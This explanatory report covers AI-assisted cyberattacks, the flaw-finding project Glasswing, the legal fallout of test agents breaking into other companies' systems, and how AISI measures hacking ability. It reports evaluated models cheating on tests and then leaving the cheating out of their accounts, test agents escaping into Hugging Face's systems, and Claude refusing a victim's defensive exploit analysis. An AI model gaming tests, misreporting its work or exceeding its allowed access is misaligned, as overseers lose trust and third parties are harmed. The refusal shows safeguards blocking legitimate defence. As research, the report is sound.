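| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least 9 compromised |
| A Chinese-speaking attacker, who also used Claude Code | Three South Korean banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
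| A South Korean gang | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen, seven suspects arrested |

Some reports do not clearly separate attempts from successes. The FBI said the ConnectWise attack opened access to more than 2,250 customers, but Microsoft reported attempts to get into that many, and the security company Huntress could identify only 162 compromises. For Vapor Panda, The Vanguard USA reported about 140 breached targets, far more than the nine in iAfrica's account. Using the lower counts, Storm-0940 breached about 7 per cent of its targets and Vapor Panda 4 or 5 per cent. The true rates may be higher, since some victims will not have noticed the breach. Even these rates are worthwhile for an attacker if each attempt costs very little.

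Investigators know a fair amount about ARTEX because many of its users were careless. The security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted its dashboard, 1,608 of them open to the internet, and could read the databases of ten. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents attacking decoy machines it had set up. These findings are good evidence that people are using the tool for crime, but they can't reliably show how many, because legitimate testers also use ARTEX and competent criminals are less likely to leave their dashboards exposed. It is also unclear how much the operators steered the agents in each attack.

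The FBI found that attackers mostly connected ARTEX to Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family. It said they chose these models because the models were capable and cheap, and showed no visible resistance when the user presented the work as security testing. Attackers may therefore be avoiding American models because of their safeguards, but the lower price of the Chinese models would also explain the choice. The bank attacker's use of Claude Code shows that the safeguards do not stop every attacker.

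A published scaffold is as hard to recall as a published model. This tool's developer, who denied any part in the attacks, took down the original on 8 October, but by then others had copied and modified it, and someone was selling a commercial version.

None of this required the skills that Astra showed in OpenAI's tests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, these tools mostly exploit leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that the NCSC thinks they give attackers more speed and persistence at a lower cost, but no new abilities. The FBI stresses that people with "minimal technical expertise" can now run complex attacks on many targets at once. Both can be right, because a tool that does only what an ordinary hacker could do is still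 a serious problem if it lets far more people do it.

The number of attacks also seems to have risen. The NCSC reports a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. El Balad's *FBI يطلق برنامجاً لمواجهة الهجمات السيبرانية المدعومة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), an Egyptian report, cites a Reuters survey of 16 technology, security and insurance companies, several of which saw intrusions rise by 30 to 100 per cent in October. The timing fits the spread of ARTEX, but the survey counted intrusions of all kinds, so it cannot show that AI caused the rise. Some of the companies also sell protection against intrusions.

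The US government responded on 30 November with Countershift, a 90-day campaign in which the FBI advises companies, local governments and utilities through all 55 of its field offices. Its recommendations include deciding in advance who may cut off an account in an emergency and planning how to keep essential services going during an attack, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*. A day later the US cybersecurity agency CISA named ARTEX and four similar tools that it had seen attackers use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026).

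### The attack on Britain's benefits department

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions to millions of people in Britain, detected an intruder's activity on the night of Thursday 26 November 2026. It took some services offline as a precaution, and several were still down on Saturday, when it confirmed that the cause was a deliberate attack. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that payments continued as normal and that the department had found no evidence that personal details were stolen. The department described an "attempt" to get into its systems, which does not make clear how far the attackers got.

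The public evidence that AI was involved is thin so far. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. But the government has not named the tools or explained what they did, and the investigation is unfinished. Burnham may well have seen evidence that the public has not. Until the government publishes more, outsiders can't learn much from the case about what AI adds to an attack.

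The attack shows how a defender's caution can cause disruption. The department itself switched services off, so people could not update their details or attend some appointments, even though the attackers are not known to have damaged anything. An attacker who wanted to disrupt many public bodies might need only limited access to each.

### Whether European law covers testing

Classifiers and account checks are meant to stop customers from misusing a model. They offer no protection when a developer turns them off for a test, as OpenAI and Anthropic did before their models broke into other companies' systems. The European Commission is considering whether those incidents violated the EU's AI Act.

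Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the Commission sent them formal requests for information about their security, their monitoring and their use of outside evaluators. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had asked questions and was assessing the answers. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

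The companies' best legal defence may be that the models were still being tested. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. This is especially important in the Hugging Face case, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model. A Commission official said instead that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would begin to apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

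Under that reading, two companies could run the same careless test, and the law would apply only to the one whose model happened to escape. Bloomberg's sources describe another approach, which treats the incidents as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research. The violation would then occur before the escape and depend on the company's conduct instead of luck, but the Commission would also become more involved in research that the Act was written to exempt. If the lawyers who favour the narrow reading are right, the Act covers the version of a model that refuses to hack for customers, but not the unreleased version that broke into Hugging Face.

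## Finding and fixing flaws first: what defenders gain

Safeguards and delayed releases give defenders time, but that helps little unless they use it to repair their systems. Defenders can look for flaws with the same models that attackers would use, because a model searches in the same way whoever is using it. The two sides differ in what they have to do after finding a flaw.

### What each side has that the other lacks

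A software company has its own source code and can search it for flaws before anyone else sees the product. Saxe told ChinaTalk that this was a huge strategic advantage. He recalled that a Google team had found and fixed thousands of bugs, probably in the Chrome browser, and seemed to have done so before attackers could exploit them. Some companies also get the best models first. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, it gave Mythos Preview to Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others while withholding it from the public.

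Defenders also control their own networks, so they can switch machines off, change passwords and watch the traffic. Schneier points out in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that defenders who patch a flaw deny it to attackers forever.

But an attacker needs only one way in. He doesn't have to test a patch or keep a service running for customers, and he may not care if his exploit crashes half the machines he tries it on. He can also use a flaw in a common component against every product that contains the component, while fixing the flaw may require the makers of all those products to cooperate.

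### Where the time goes

Mythos Preview found a serious flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. According to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*, the model built an exploit that would let an attacker run a fake bank website customers could not tell from the real one. The library's maintainers have fixed the flaw, but a company that builds wolfSSL into a camera or a router still has to add the fix to its product, and the owner then has to install it. Schneier notes that much of the software in such devices has no security team to update it, and that some of it can't be patched.

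Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws Claude finds in open-source software, which shows where the delays are. These are the figures for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude suspects a flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm has reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm has confirmed it | 6,009 |
| The maintainers have received a report | 5,087 |
| The maintainers have replied | 3,635 |
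| The maintainers have released a fix | 629 |

Findings can skip some of these stages. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for every report.

The first delay is in checking. Even if the firms did all their reviews so far in the seven months after Glasswing began, they would need nearly three more years at that pace to clear the backlog, and Claude keeps adding to it.

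The next delay is with the maintainers. In May, a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. At that rate, a maintainer who received ten flaws and fixed them one after another would need 20 weeks. Schneier doubts that AI will become as good at patching flaws as at finding them, because making sure a patch doesn't break anything else takes more testing and a better understanding of the whole program.

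Installing the update is the last stage and often the longest. Large organisations test an update before they install it, since a faulty one could stop the business. Meanwhile, attackers can learn from the patch where the flaw was. Schneier suggests that AI could shorten this stage by testing updates on a copy of the organisation's systems. If it can't, attackers will use each published fix to break into organisations that are slow to install it.

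Researchers who find a flaw in software usually keep it secret for a while so that the software's maker can fix it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others. The new deadlines apply to flaws Anthropic reports from January 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, will also move from 90 days to 30 in January 2028.

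Anthropic's two reasons were that fixes no longer have to be made at human speed and that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. The second is a good reason, because secrecy helps less if attackers will soon find the flaw anyway. The first does not fit Anthropic's own figures, in which maintainers had fixed only 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic seems to recognise this problem, since it also gave maintainers 30 extra days for serious flaws that had already passed the old deadline.

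A list of thousands of known but unfixed flaws would be valuable to an attacker. Nick Reese, who teaches at New York University, called the collection a "big target" in IT Brew's *Security pros see Anthropic’s AI assistance as boost for bug fixers—mostly* (2026).

### More flaws on record than ever

By mid-November, public records for 2026 listed more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic, a French technology site, took this figure from the security company VulnCheck, which attributes most of the increase to AI. According to Krebs on Security, Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year. Microsoft attributed the volume to language models.

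Many of these flaws had been there for years, and defenders can only fix the ones they know about, so a larger total is not bad news in itself. Microsoft bundles its fixes, so customers don't have to install 1,400 separate updates, although a bigger bundle has more ways to break something.

VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded vulnerabilities, and that this share has stayed about the same. If so, the number of exploited flaws still roughly doubled in a year, because 1.4 per cent of 100,000 vulnerabilities is 1,400, while the same share of the 2025 total would be under 700. The estimate also includes only the attacks that somebody noticed.

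Attackers leave most available exploits unused. IT Brew reports that in 2025 VulnCheck tracked exploits for 10,480 vulnerabilities, many times the number attackers are known to have used that year. A criminal who already has a few reliable ways into thousands of companies has little reason to learn new ones.

### The dispute over Project Glasswing

VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity argues in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Glasswing has given defenders much less than Anthropic promised. Anthropic's public ledger of reported flaws listed 217 as fixed by 2 November. Another 4,866 were with maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). In the previous two months, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.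 Garrity could trace 442 entries in the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and attackers had exploited two of them.

Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 fixes, while the ledger gives 217 entries the status "fixed". *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the dashboard includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never replied to the report. In late May the dashboard showed 97 fixes for 1,596 reports. The increase since then works out to nearly 100 fixes a month, so the work doesn't appear to have stalled. But Anthropic sent maintainers more than six new reports for each fix, so the backlog grew by either count.

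The ledger also leaves out most of the project. Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, while Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found 5,500 by October. Companies like Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products without the fixes appearing in the ledger. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. Garrity may therefore be judging Glasswing by about 4 per cent of its findings, but outsiders can't check the other 96 per cent. The 129,000 figure comes from a survey of some of the partners and counts flaws found, which may be many more than were fixed.

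Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so Garrity is wrong to take the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait in a queue. There is better evidence for his worry. VulnCheck had earlier noticed several patches that predated Anthropic's reports of the flaws, and a company called AISLE found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

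The low number of exploited flaws, two out of 442, is ambiguous too. Garrity thinks it undermines Anthropic's warnings, but we would also expect a low number if defenders were finding flaws privately and fixing them before attackers could exploit them.

His criticism of the reports themselves is harder to answer. Anthropic says 94.2 per cent of findings turn out to be real, but that figure covers only the 17 per cent that outside firms have reviewed. Anthropic also runs a scanner that sends maintainers findings no person has checked. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, published 34 of these reports. They rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen cites another comparison in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. Since late October, curl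 has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because it receives so many. Maintainers overwhelmed by weak reports may take longer to reach serious ones.

Both sides have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells models. The evidence suggests that Glasswing has greatly helped large companies that employ security engineers, but has so far given open-source maintainers more work than they can handle. According to the Atlantic Council, seven organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave $12.5 million in March to help maintainers sort and fix the flaws reported to them. TNW (2026) reports that Anthropic added a $35 million fund in August, but in credits, which pay for more AI work rather than more of the maintainers' time.

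### Will the flaws run out?

Ed Skoudis, president of the SANS Technology Institute, a college for security professionals, told IT Brew that Glasswing was a chance to "drain the swamp". If defenders remove the flaws first, attackers who later get a similar model will find nothing to exploit. A program has a finite number of flaws, and defenders need to remove only those that an attacker's model could find.

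Jack Cable, who worked on the US government's guidance on secure software design, makes a related argument in a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026). Nearly all the flaws the best models find belong to familiar classes, and developers have known for decades how to prevent some of those classes on a large scale. For example, some programming languages prevent most memory errors, so a company that rewrites a program in one of them also removes flaws that nobody has found yet.

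One reader replied to an essay on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, that finding and patching a few flaws doesn't help much, because attackers then face a system with 80 exploitable parts instead of 100. The arithmetic supports this if every flaw is equally easy to find. If an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of finding each flaw, the chance of finding at least one is 99.4 per cent with 100 flaws (1 − 0.95^100) and 98.3 per cent with 80. It falls to about half only when 14 are left.

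The result changes if some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose the attacker's model can find only 25 of the 100 flaws, with a 20 per cent chance of finding each, and the defenders have a similar model, so the 20 flaws they fix are all among those 25. The attacker's chance then falls from 99.6 to 67 per cent. The same amount of work helps the defenders much more, because every flaw they fixed was one the attacker could have found.

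But a stronger model can find flaws that a weaker one missed. Mozilla had already used Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox 148, and two versions later it found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview. Fixing every flaw that one model can find may protect a program only until the next model comes out.

New code also adds new flaws. Schneier wrote in April 2026 that programs written by AI were generally full of vulnerabilities, partly because the people ordering them did not understand security. Suppose a company's software has 500 findable flaws. If its engineers remove 60 a month and new code adds 40, they will have removed them all in 25 months. If AI doubles the amount of new code and the code's quality stays the same, 80 new flaws arrive each month and the engineers never finish. The company can avoid this if it searches new code for flaws before release, or if AI gets better at writing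 secure code. Schneier expects AI-written code to become more secure but doesn't know by how much.

Another reader of Hanson's blog objected that defenders don't have to fix every flaw, because good security has several layers and an attacker has to get through each of them. This is the best answer to the claim that software has too many flaws to fix, because it changes the goal from flawless software to networks that can survive a flaw.

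### A few dangerous years

In *The Coming Hackastrophe*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson takes roughly the view that defenders will win eventually but that the period before then is dangerous. He argues that programmers have long known how to write fairly secure software, but companies rushed their products to market instead. Those products survived because finding the holes took people a lot of work. Once AI can do that work with little human effort, attackers will benefit at once, while defenders will have to rewrite much of the world's software, and AI has few examples of secure software to learn from.

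Hanson expects that within a few years attackers may be able to hack most software cheaply, and that this may continue for a few more years. Companies would respond by offering fewer programs with fewer features. One reader predicted that if people had to stop relying on software, they would have to do so for at least five years. Another thought Hanson had overlooked how AI could help defenders watch for break-ins while they repaired their code. Hanson relies on security experts' opinion that holes are much easier to find than to patch. The Glasswing figures support that opinion for open-source projects, but Mozilla's 271 fixes show that a well-staffed organisation can keep up for a while.

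Adkins, Evron and Schneier described in October 2025 how defenders might come out ahead, in four overlapping phases:

1. AI makes individual vulnerability researchers more productive.
2. Vulnerability research becomes a routine service that any organisation can use.
3. Software companies build it into development, so that they fix flaws before release.
4. Organisations find and patch flaws in all the software they run, without waiting for its makers.

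They call the last phase the self-healing network, and they describe the whole sequence as speculation. By late 2026 the first phase was well under way and large companies had begun the third. The fourth raises legal problems as well as technical ones, because somebody has to pay if a customer's own patch breaks the product. Schneier thinks software licences would have to change. An AI with permission to rewrite everything on a network would also be a very attractive target, and he doubts anyone will ever fully stop attackers from manipulating such systems.

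Saxe thinks AI has helped defenders more than attackers so far, and that it would decisively favour defenders if they used it as well as possible. Tens of thousands of AI agents could follow up alerts that a few dozen people now sort through. But he expects adoption to be slow and uneven. Some financial companies have hundreds of security staff, while a regional hospital network may have one IT person and another who has picked up some security. Defenders at Google could therefore gain the advantage years before those at the hospital network do.

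This view fits the evidence from 2026 better than either simpler view. Its weakness is that "eventually" has no date, so its supporters can always count a bad year as part of the transition.

### Evidence that would separate these views

Measuring how often independent searches find the same flaws would help estimate how many remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a program and another finds 80, with 40 on both lists. The estimated total is 100 × 80 / 40 = 200. The teams have found 140 of them, so about 60 remain. If only four flaws were on both lists, the estimate would be 2,000, and removing them all would look hopeless.

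The method probably underestimates the total number of flaws, because both teams will find the easy ones and the calculation leaves out flaws that neither model can find. Anthropic's remark that different models increasingly find the same bugs suggests that the supply is limited, but estimating its size requires an actual overlap rate.

Researchers could also run each new model on the same code, changed only to fix the flaws that earlier models found. If each model finds fewer new serious flaws than the last, the optimists are right about that program. For new code, researchers could count the flaws per thousand lines that remain after the usual checks, and compare programs written with and without AI.

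The length of the transition depends more on how quickly organisations install patches. If hospitals and water companies still take months to install a patch in 2028, faster discovery may do them more harm than good, because each published patch shows attackers another flaw. Records of how intruders got in would also help show whether attackers' methods are changing. Saxe says that attackers still rely mostly on tricking people and on flaws that are already public, so a growing share of break-ins through zero-days would be a sign of change. He knows of no government body in the United States or a friendly country that tracks such signals together, and he wants to found an organisation that would.

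### When Claude refused to help Hugging Face

Hugging Face used its own AI models to detect the OpenAI agents that broke into its servers in July 2026. It then tried to use Claude Opus and Claude Fable for its defence, but they refused. According to BTPM, Hugging Face complained that the models' safeguards treated analysing an exploit the same as launching one. It turned instead to a model from Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

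OpenAI had switched off the filters on its own agents for the test, so safeguards hindered only the victim in this attack. The same would be true if a criminal attacked with an open model. Stamos blamed the White House, whose restrictions had made American models harder to use for defence. Anthropic had brought Fable back with its stricter classifier less than two weeks earlier.

The episode shows that safeguards can fail defenders when they most need help. It is much weaker evidence that safeguards do more harm than good overall, because nobody can count the attackers who gave up after a refusal.

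Vetted access is meant to solve this problem. Since October, Anthropic has offered approved security teams a "Defense" tier with fewer restrictions for responding to incidents and analysing malicious software, according to CNA. But an organisation may not have time to apply during a break-in, so it would need to have approval already or keep an open model ready.

### Defences that work against unknown flaws

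After AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC's Peter Haigh gave organisations a list of precautions, which Infosecurity Magazine reported in December 2026. Some help even when the attacker has a zero-day, because they don't depend on anyone knowing about the flaw.

| NCSC's advice | Value against a flaw that defenders don't know about |
|---|---|
| Take services off the internet if they don't need it, and put others behind a company login or private connection | High, because an attacker can't exploit a flaw he can't reach |
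| Know which systems are connected and who is responsible for them | Indirect, because it speeds up everything else |
| Find and fix vulnerabilities within hours, not days | None until someone discovers the flaw |
| Monitor continuously and respond quickly | High, if someone can act before the intruder finishes |
| Be able to isolate and restore systems while keeping critical services running | High, because it limits the damage however the intruder got in |
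| Take old systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them | High, because it removes their unknown flaws along with the known ones |
| Use passkeys, protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse for an attack | Moderate to high, because most of this hinders the intruder after he gets in or helps the victim recover |

A passkey is a login that relies on a secret stored on the user's device, so there is no password to guess or steal. It can't stop an exploit that bypasses the login, but it makes it harder for the intruder to use one captured machine to get into the next. In the experiments that set AI attackers against AI defenders, putting barriers between parts of the network and changing passwords seemed to help more than spotting the intruder early.

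None of these measures gives complete protection. The software that provides a private connection can have unknown flaws, and it is exposed to the internet by design. An attacker with several zero-days can use one at each barrier, although each costs money to find and using it risks revealing it.

Fixing flaws within hours is the hardest advice to follow, because it leaves little time to test patches. Defenders can isolate a vulnerable system until its patch is ready. Schneier suggests putting an AI in front of software that nobody can patch, to inspect incoming data and block attacks.

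Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice is new but said it had become more urgent. Organisations that have ignored it for years often had a reason. A hospital can't simply disconnect an old computer that runs the only scanner in the building, and replacing the scanner takes money that no security agency can provide.

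## What the tests can and cannot measure

How urgently a hospital should replace that scanner depends partly on what attackers' models can do and how fast those models are improving. Much of the British government's information on this comes from AISI, which tracks progress by time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. These horizons have doubled every few months since late 2024. The exact pace is uncertain, and most of the known problems with the measure make the newest models look weaker than they are.

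### From timed experts to one number

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, developed the method at METR for programming work. They collected 170 tasks, ranging from a one-second choice to a 30-hour project, and timed skilled professionals on most of them. The geometric mean of the successful times became the length of the task. They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and recorded each run as a success or a failure. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve, which describes how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer:

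p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which p is one half. β sets how steeply p falls as t increases. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80 per cent horizon, h × 0.25^(1/β).

Kwa and colleagues found 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons. A ratio of five corresponds to a slope, β, of about 0.86. With that slope, a model that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks succeeds 80 per cent of the time on 12-minute tasks and 20 per cent of the time on five-hour tasks. As *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out, the horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended. A model might need only 20 minutes for a task that takes a person eight hours.

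AISI applies the same steps to its narrow cyber suite, a set of capture-the-flag tasks in which a model breaks into a small, self-contained system and retrieves a hidden string. AISI's *More compute, more capability* calls its curve a "penalised-logistic fit", which is the same kind of curve with a penalty that stops sparse data from producing extreme values. AISI usually reports the 80 per cent horizon and counts only successes within a fixed token budget. It has timed experts on over a third of its tasks and uses specialists' estimates for the rest. METR relies less on estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29 per cent of the times in METR's later set of 228 tasks are estimates.

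### Two trends and two models above them

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. Leaving out any single model changes the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's results on software tasks. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 later performed well above both trends.

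AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80 per cent of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. Six months later, the slower trend, which doubles every 8 months, gives about 27 minutes, and the faster one, which doubles every 4.7 months, gives about 39 minutes. Mythos Preview, announced a little over six months after Sonnet 4.5, was far above both trends. With the same budget, it solved all six of the suite's tasks of more than eight hours on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and it solved the last one every time once AISI removed the token limit.

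If the horizon had jumped from 16 minutes to eight hours, it would have doubled about every five weeks. AISI's later estimate is lower, at roughly two hours for the best models with 2.5 million tokens, though that is still about three times the horizon expected from the faster trend. The curve covers every task, so a model that solves all the longest ones can still have a much shorter horizon if it fails on others. An early version of Mythos Preview solved the suite's expert-level tasks only 73 per cent of the time, even with 50 million tokens. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the suite.

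In May, AISI could not tell whether the two models marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. The Astra models' later success on Zero Energy makes a one-off jump less likely, but AISI does not use its ranges to calculate horizons.

### What a doubling means

A doubling time is easiest to interpret if every doubling is about equally hard to achieve. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether this holds by estimating, from METR's data for 26 AI systems, how a task's difficulty rises with the time it takes a person. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

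Their tasks were in software, and hacking tasks may have a flat stretch elsewhere or none at all. If hacking tasks have the same flat stretch, the rise from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to half an hour was a small gain, and the rise from half an hour to two hours was a large one.

Horizons also do not show why agents fail on long tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a person. Under that rule, a model that succeeds 80 per cent of the time at 16 minutes would succeed half the time at about 50 minutes, a ratio of 3.1. In METR's data the ratio is between four and six, so success falls more slowly than Ord's rule predicts as tasks get longer. Ord later concluded that the risk probably declines as an agent gets further into a task.

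*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that the horizon data can't support this conclusion, because the same pattern would appear if the risk stayed constant within each task but some tasks were harder than others. Which explanation is right affects whether an attacker would do better to let a struggling agent continue or to move on to another victim. Researchers can separate the two explanations by running the same agent repeatedly on the same tasks, but not by drawing a curve across different tasks.

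### The token limit

The 2.5-million-token limit is a fortieth of what AISI allows on its ranges. Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each task with the task's human time and found a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. An eight-hour task therefore needs roughly four to eight times as many tokens as a one-hour task. A low limit stops the agent on the longest tasks first, and the result looks the same as a lack of skill. No model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

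When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated horizon at the frontier rose from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around four hours. Because newer models make better use of a large budget, the lower limit also understates progress from one model to the next. Over the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the same correction applied to the 4.7-month doubling time, it would fall to just under three months.

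AISI keeps the low limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare new models with old ones, and because without it the best models succeed so often that their horizons cannot be calculated. The limit now accounts for part of the test's difficulty, so the horizon increasingly measures how efficiently a model uses tokens as well as what it can do. Efficiency also helps attackers, but they can use far more tokens than the test allows, since 50 million cost about $10.

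### Six long tasks and a ceiling

To find the point where a model's success rate drops below 80 per cent, AISI needs tasks on which the model often fails. The longest task in its suite takes an expert 12 hours, and the best models solve nearly all the long ones. Their true horizon could be 15 hours or 150, and AISI couldn't tell which from this suite. The estimate of 14 hours with 50 million tokens is longer than the longest task, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's software tasks have a similar ceiling. *The Customer Is the Builder* follows METR's rule of leaving out models with 50 per cent horizons above 16 hours when it fits a trend.

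The estimate could also be too high because there are only six long tasks. A model that can solve 61 per cent of all hacking tasks of that length, and always fails at the rest, would still have about a 5 per cent chance of solving six chosen at random. Running each task many times doesn't fix this, because it only measures how reliable the model is on those six.

The human times could be too high or too low, because few experts have attempted the longest tasks and a different group might have been much faster or slower. In one of METR's experiments, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained it. If the same held for hacking, a task that takes an outsider 16 minutes might take someone who knows the system one to three minutes. The outsider's time is probably the right comparison for an attacker who has never seen the victim's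 network, but not for a dishonest employee.

People also failed often in METR's original study. Only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues used only the successful ones to set each task's length. If people who would have needed longer tended to give up, the recorded times are too short, and so are the models' horizons.

### Tools, refusals and artificial tasks

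AISI runs the suite with a simple scaffold, and a better one might raise the scores considerably. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found that matching the scaffold to the model improved results by up to 2.6 times in contests where agents attack and defend at the same time. That comparison used 2025 models, and newer ones may depend less on the scaffold or make better use of it.

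A capable model can fail a test for reasons unrelated to its skill. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI reviewed 6,390 records of test runs and found cases where models refused the task or tools did not work properly.

The token limit, the simple scaffold, the ceiling and the faulty runs all reduce scores, especially those of the newest models. The horizon is therefore more likely to understate than overstate how well a model does tasks like those in the suite.

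The estimate in hours may still exaggerate how well the model would carry out a real attack. Every task in the suite has a solution, a clear goal and a string that proves success, whereas a real intruder may spend a week on a system with no usable flaw. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues found that models answered about 70 per cent of questions about security correctly but managed only 20 to 40 per cent in the attack-and-defence contests. METR scored its longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features such as a changing environment or limited resources, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But models improved about as fast on the messy tasks as on the tidy ones, which is some reason to trust the trend more than the estimate in hours.

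### Leaked answers

A model that has seen the solution to a 12-hour task can finish it in minutes, and its horizon rises as if it had done 12 hours of work. This could greatly affect the results because the suite has so few long tasks. AISI keeps its tasks private, so a model is unlikely to have seen the exact answers in training, though many published exercises use similar tricks. Models are more likely to have seen answers to public tests, so OpenAI assembled fresh browser flaws to test Astra.

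Keeping test tasks private is only a partial solution, because outsiders then can't check whether the tasks are realistic or fairly scored. An evaluator could publish a few tasks and retire them, or let another institute examine the full set in confidence.

### Cheating

An agent with hacking tools can also attack the test itself. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal that falls outside the task's scope or breaks its rules, whether or not the model intends to deceive. An automated monitor checked five models' runs on hacking tasks and found that all five had tried to cheat, though none had been told to.

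The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. GPT-5.4's rate comes from 67 of 475 runs, so chance alone could move it by about three percentage points. If AISI ran the other models about as often, chance could easily explain the order of the three OpenAI models, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably real. AISI found no clear link between a model's skill and how often it cheated, and it thinks the developer's training methods matter more.

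The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the test software for the answer. A set-up error gave one model a task with no solution, and it tried to reach AISI's own systems from outside and set off an alarm.

When asked about their cheating afterwards, the models often failed to mention what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some called a prohibited action permissible, which AISI thinks may be a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was only slightly more useful. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87 per cent of its cheating, and that Sol's reasoning gave no sign of cheating in 40 per cent of cases.

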